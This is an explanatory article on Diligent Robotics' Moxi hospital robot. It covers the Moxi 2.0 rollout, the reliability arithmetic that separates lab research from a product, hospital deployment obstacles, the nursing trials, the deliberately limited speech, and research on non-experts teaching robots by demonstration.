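Diligent Robotics began delivering Moxi 2.0 on August 17, 2026. The first customers included Endeavor Health Edward Hospital, Providence Saint John's Health Center and Children's Hospital Los Angeles. Diligent says the new robot has ten times the computing power of the old one, interprets its surroundings 10 to 15 times faster and can work up to 18 hours a day. Diligent also introduced the world model, which it says will improve as the fleet gains experience. The October 2025 plans included a more ambitious end-to-end model that would turn sensor data directly into movement. It is unclear from the August announcement whether such a model controls Moxi.

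The robot's base may also change. Fetch Robotics, which made the first Moxi's base, had become part of Zebra Technologies, and Zebra decided in 2025 to wind down its mobile robot business. Skild AI bought Zebra's robotics division in April 2026. Diligent said it had designed Moxi 2.0 to work with either the Fetch base or a different one, according to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026). A different base could accelerate and turn differently, which would make some older driving data less useful.

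Moxi's new kinds of work are mostly still in the future. Thomaz told AWS that she could see Moxi doing more dexterous tasks eventually. On December 3, 2026, the medical technology company BD (2026) and Diligent announced that they were exploring the future of robotics in pharmacies. Moxi had already made 300,000 pharmacy deliveries by October 2025, and the announcement does not by itself show that the robot has learned a new pharmacy task.

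Diligent has not published a measure of how much Moxi has improved by learning from fleet data. Its advertisement for a navigation engineer lists "fewer interventions" as an aim, and the August announcement says Moxi 2.0 can resolve more situations independently, but neither includes a figure. Children's Hospital Los Angeles reported that its use of Moxi rose by more than 10 percent in the second quarter of 2026, but this was before the rollout began, and staff can use a robot more even if it hasn't improved.

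A useful measure would be how often a person had to step in per 1,000 deliveries, before and after a software update, in the same hospitals and on the same hardware. Diligent changed the computer, the sensors and the model together in Moxi 2.0, so even if interventions fall, it will be hard to tell how much of the drop is due to the data.

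## What separates a laboratory method from a hospital product

When Roberts asked Thomaz in April 2022 for one lesson she had learned at Diligent, she described the difference between research and practice, using a distinction she credited to Starr Corbin, her vice president of engineering. A feature is complete once the research team has demonstrated that it works and is a good solution. It is production ready only after further engineering, when customers can depend on it. Thomaz said her biggest lesson was probably how much work, and how many people, it takes to get from the first stage to the second. That work also strongly affects how quickly the company can release anything new.

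### Why 99 percent is not enough

An invented example shows why the second stage is so demanding. Suppose a delivery consists of 20 steps, such as calling an elevator or getting through a door, and a failure at any step ruins the delivery. If the steps fail independently and each one works with probability p, then

chance of a successful delivery = p²⁰

The table uses 30,000 deliveries because the fleet makes roughly that many in a month. None of the percentages were measured on Moxi.

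| Reliability of each step | Successful deliveries | Failures in 30,000 deliveries | Test attempts needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | about 5,500 | 300 |
| 99.9% | 98% | about 600 | 3,000 |
| 99.95% | 99% | about 300 | 6,000 |

The last column shows how much testing is needed to be confident that a step is this reliable. If a step failed once in 1,000 attempts on average, engineers would see 3,000 attempts without a failure only about 5 percent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Laboratory studies rarely run that long. In Chu and Thomaz's 2015 experiment, the robot exploring alone made 100 attempts at each affordance. That was enough to compare ways of teaching, but too few to distinguish a skill that succeeds 99 percent of the time from one that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time.

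Retrying failed steps makes deliveries much more reliable. If the robot detects nine out of ten failures and makes one more attempt each time, a step that works 99 percent of the time on the first try ends in failure only about 0.11 percent of the time, and 98 percent of deliveries succeed. Thomaz described this approach in early 2020 in IEEE Spectrum's *How Diligent's Robots Are Making a Difference in Texas Hospitals*. Moxi learned what its sensors should register during successful and failed grasps, so it could retry until the readings matched a success. The arithmetic assumes that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but if a cart is blocking the button, the robot will fail twice for the same reason. Other failures are too rare to show up in one hospital's tests, which is a reason to pool data from the fleet.

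### The "fully autonomous" prototype of 2018

Thomaz had sounded more confident in September 2018, when Diligent introduced the Moxi prototype. She told Ackerman that it was "fully autonomous" and "already quite successful at manipulating a wide range of tasks". In the company's video, the robot dropped items into a compartment on its base, but Ackerman could not tell what happened at its destination. The robot would have to take the items out again, and he wondered whether it could even see into the compartment. He also said that if the prototype worked perfectly, it would already be a commercial product.

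In 2022 Thomaz told Roberts that this prototype had looked much like the current Moxi but was "completely different" in the reliability and robustness of its hardware and software. Her remark supports Ackerman's caution but does not contradict what she said in 2018, because an "autonomous" prototype can complete a task without help and still fail too often for a hospital. "Quite successful" is harder to assess because she gave no success rate.

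Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K*, the annual report that Diligent's new owner filed with US regulators in March 2026, uses the word "autonomous" loosely. It describes Moxi as operating autonomously in hospitals, but acknowledges elsewhere that all automated delivery robots need some human involvement, such as loading, maintenance and remote supervision. Serve also argues that a safe robot that never needs people takes substantially more time and money to build than one that can rely on occasional help. This suggests that "production ready" more realistically means that deliveries seldom fail and that someone can step in before a failure causes problems. Kashani wrote that hospitals have "zero tolerance for unreliable systems", but he did not say what failure rate they would accept.

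### Wi-Fi, locked drawers and crowded hallways

Some of the obstacles Thomaz described in 2022 had little to do with robot learning. Moxi connects regularly to cloud services, and she told Roberts that her team had "no clue how terrible hospital WiFi was going to be". The engineers spent a long time building a backup that switches to LTE, a mobile phone network, but uses it sparingly because the data costs money. A weak signal also breaks the assumption of independent failures in the calculation above, because one dead zone can disrupt several steps of the same delivery and affects every robot that passes through it.

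The Robot Report wrote in August 2026 that, according to Diligent, Moxi 2.0 runs all its safety and autonomy software on board, so it can finish a task without Wi-Fi, and it can still fall back on a mobile network. If this works as described, it is better than a backup connection alone, since mobile networks have dead zones too. T-Mobile is also helping Diligent plan private 5G networks for hospitals.

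Moxi's containers were another problem. During the research trials of 2018 and 2019, they were open, and staff could put anything in them. But hospitals wanted to know who had taken each item out, which limited what they would let the robot carry, so Diligent switched to the badge-locked containers that Moxi has now. A more skilful arm would not have solved this problem, which Diligent learned about only by working with customers.

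Moving people and beds are closer to a traditional robotics problem. WNCG called the hospital hallway "semi-structured" because the stockroom and the nurses' station stay where they are while people move unpredictably between them. Thomaz told Olsen that Moxi plans its route from the fixed walls and reassesses everything else 60 times a second. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second moves only 2.5 cm between checks. The robot can detect a person very quickly, but it still has to predict where they are going and decide whether to wait or go around.

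Diligent had expected Moxi to deal mostly with nurses and doctors, but patients and visiting families sought it out within the first two weeks of the trials. Thomaz told IEEE Spectrum that in Houston, people taking selfies could hold the robot up for 10 or 15 minutes on one skyway, while a hallway two floors down was always empty. Choosing the quieter route was a practical fix that required knowing how people moved through the hospital. Diligent had not yet worked out a polite way for Moxi to leave a conversation.

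### What nurses wanted once they had seen the robot

Diligent learned much of this during the Texas trials. Thomaz told Roberts that the team spent the first nine months of 2018 building the prototype, then about a year working with four nursing units, six to eight weeks with each. Engineers, product staff and eventually everyone else in the company took turns on the units, a week or two at a time.

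Accounts of the trials' length differ. Six to eight weeks in each of four units adds up to 24 to 32 weeks. In 2020 Thomaz put the total at more than 120 days, which matches the lower figure if she counted only weekdays. But *Diligent Robotics Announces Market Launch of Moxi and $3M Seed Funding*, published in Healthcare Facilities Today in 2019, described "month-long trials". The longer figure may include time that Diligent's staff spent on a unit without the robot running. One of the four hospitals was a children's hospital, and more than 125 nurses and other clinicians took part.

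The team asked nurses what they would want a robot to do. Thomaz said the nurses had no good ideas until they saw one, and then their suggestions became useful. This is a reason to put a prototype in a hospital well before it is ready for production. Diligent quickly mocked up and tried any reasonable suggestion. It turned down a few because the object was too heavy for the arm or too wide for the gripper, and dropped others because only one hospital wanted them. One site was keen for Moxi to bring patients water before their medicines, but other hospitals considered this nice to have.

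Moxi's most valuable job turned out to be delivery between departments. It could also help with supplies inside a nursing unit, but Thomaz said that fetching things from far away saved nurses much more time. According to *Nurse's Mechanical Helper*, the American Nurses Association assessed Moxi in three Texas hospitals in 2020 and found, with some reservations, that it made nurses more productive and reduced their feelings of burnout. Those findings don't show how reliably each part of the robot worked.

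### How the choice of job changed the arm's work

Delivery between departments needs less of the teaching Thomaz had studied. In early 2020, Moxi was still collecting supplies from storerooms that staff also used. Thomaz told IEEE Spectrum that coping with the resulting uncertainty was "the entire focus of our human-guided learning approach". Diligent had a process for teaching Moxi each supply room. The robot used visual cues to locate itself and find the bins, and learned how to grasp each category of object. The bins rarely moved, so they varied mainly in how full they were. Thomaz called this "very structured manipulation" and said the company was not attempting general-purpose manipulation.

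The robot also needed somewhere to put the supplies. About half the trial hospitals already had a suitable drawer outside the patient's room. Where there was none, Diligent installed something like a mailbox on the wall. With this small change to the building, the robot did not have to learn to leave supplies in an unfamiliar place.

When staff load and unload Moxi, it needs no storeroom skills and uses its arm mostly to get through the building. Thomaz told Demaitre (2019), in *Diligent Robotics raises $3M in seed funding, launches Moxi hospital robot*, that doors were the biggest architectural challenge. If a robot often fails to open a door, it can't be relied on to deliver anything on the other side, whereas trouble grasping one type of dressing affects only deliveries of that dressing. Giving Moxi fewer arm skills therefore made it more important that the remaining ones work reliably.

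The change was probably more gradual than Thomaz's 2022 account suggests. She told Demaitre that the initial focus was on deliveries that take nurses away from their patients, but that Diligent was still improving Moxi's dexterity so it could handle a wider variety of objects. Collecting supplies from storerooms remained part of Moxi's job after the trials ended.

The trials also made Thomaz less interested in having the robot work side by side with a nurse. Diligent had tried letting staff call Moxi over to help on the spot. She told IEEE Spectrum that a robot always available to hold something for a clinician would be "amazing", but that for now it could do more good by working through the night to prepare for the next shift. She preferred jobs that staff could hand over completely, especially if the robot could find out what was needed from the hospital's records without anyone having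 to ask. Such jobs take less of nurses' attention, but they give nurses fewer chances to teach the robot.

### Why Moxi says so little

Thomaz's laboratory spent years studying embodied dialogue, or how a robot could hold a conversation with people. She told Roberts that the work had shown her how hard the problem is and how much people want a robot to talk. Even so, Moxi has only a small stock of recorded phrases, such as one announcing that it is getting off at a particular floor. Otherwise it beeps, flashes its lights or shows information on a tablet.

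Diligent deliberately limited Moxi's speech because, Thomaz told Olsen, it did not want to "over-communicate its intelligence". Almost every hospital that adopts Moxi asks about some robot from a film, and the company has to explain what Moxi actually does. Fluent speech would encourage people to expect fluent understanding. A nurse might ask Moxi for something urgent and walk away, assuming the robot would bring it. Diligent added recognition of greetings such as "hi Moxi" during the trials, but Thomaz said in 2020 that Moxi's speech recognition went little further.

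Moxi uses its head to show people nearby what it is about to do. It looks left before turning left, and looks at a door button before reaching for it. Diligent simplified the eyes as well. Thomaz told IEEE Spectrum that laboratory robots such as Simon had realistic eyes, but that in a commercial robot each eyeball and eyelid is a motor that has to work all day, every day. Moxi has LED eyes instead, which still show where it is looking and have no moving parts to wear out.

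Even with limited speech, a robot could be taught by hand, since a teacher guiding its arm needs only a few fixed commands such as "start here". But the limit prevents people from asking Moxi in ordinary language to do a job differently, which is closer to the spoken instruction that Frasca and colleagues proposed. Conversation software has become much better since 2022, so technical difficulty is now a weaker reason for the limit. The concern about expectations remains, because a robot that talks better can't necessarily do more with its arm.

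### Teaching a robot with no expert in the room

When Moxi became a product, Diligent's engineers installed it and apparently did much of the teaching. Researchers at Georgia Tech, where Thomaz used to teach, are preparing to test what happens without such help. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, August 2026) describes a planned study in which people who look after older adults will teach a robot household tasks. Some will be professionals, such as nurses and therapists, and others will be relatives, friends or neighbours. None will have experience of robotics or computer science.

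The study will take place in the Aware Home, Georgia Tech's research house. Participants will guide a pair of JACO 2 arms by hand, the same make of arm that Moxi's prototype had. The software learns a movement from a few demonstrations and adapts it when the objects are in new positions. Participants also have to divide each task into smaller skills and combine them into what the researchers call recipes.

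One group will make three visits. On the first, they try to break tasks down themselves, then watch videos of how an expert would do it and practise teaching the robot. On the second, they teach it more tasks with automated feedback, and on the third they invent their own tasks. The other group skips the first visit. Each domain, or type of activity, has six tasks. The first group will work in 11 domains, for a total of 66 tasks per person, and the second in eight, for a total of 48.

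Three kinds of feedback replace a live expert. A foundation model, which is a large general-purpose AI model, generates feedback on whether the participant's planned skills will be enough for later tasks. The robot can also perform what it has learned, or the participant can watch a simulated performance in augmented reality, which is quicker and safer. *Teaching the Teacher* (Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues, 2026) had earlier compared a combination of the foundation model and augmented reality with each one alone and with a system that only replayed skills on the robot.

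The researchers will measure how many tasks the robot completes, how accurately participants predict its performance, and how they rate its usability, their trust in it and their workload. Accurate prediction is especially relevant to a hospital, because a teacher who wrongly believes that a skill works will stop correcting it. The group with the introductory training also gets an extra visit to practise. The planned analysis adjusts for the number of visits and demonstrations, but it may still be hard to tell how much of any benefit comes from the training. The method also still relies partly on experts, since the software recognises objects by comparing them with shapes that someone has defined in advance.

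Moorman and colleagues have published their study's design but not its results or number of participants, so the study has not yet identified any barriers. *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks $(ST)^2$* (2025), a smaller completed study, offers an example of one. In it, 16 people, 14 of them new to learning from demonstration, tested a way of teaching a robot long tasks. They marked key points to divide a task into stages, and could later let the robot work alone up to a chosen point before taking over to correct it.

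One participant marked seven points and skipped three. When the participant let the robot run to the fifth stage, it strayed so far from the expected path that the participant asked for a reset. On the next try, the participant took over after the second stage and demonstrated the rest again. The students who taught Simon with keyframes in 2012 had made a similar mistake.
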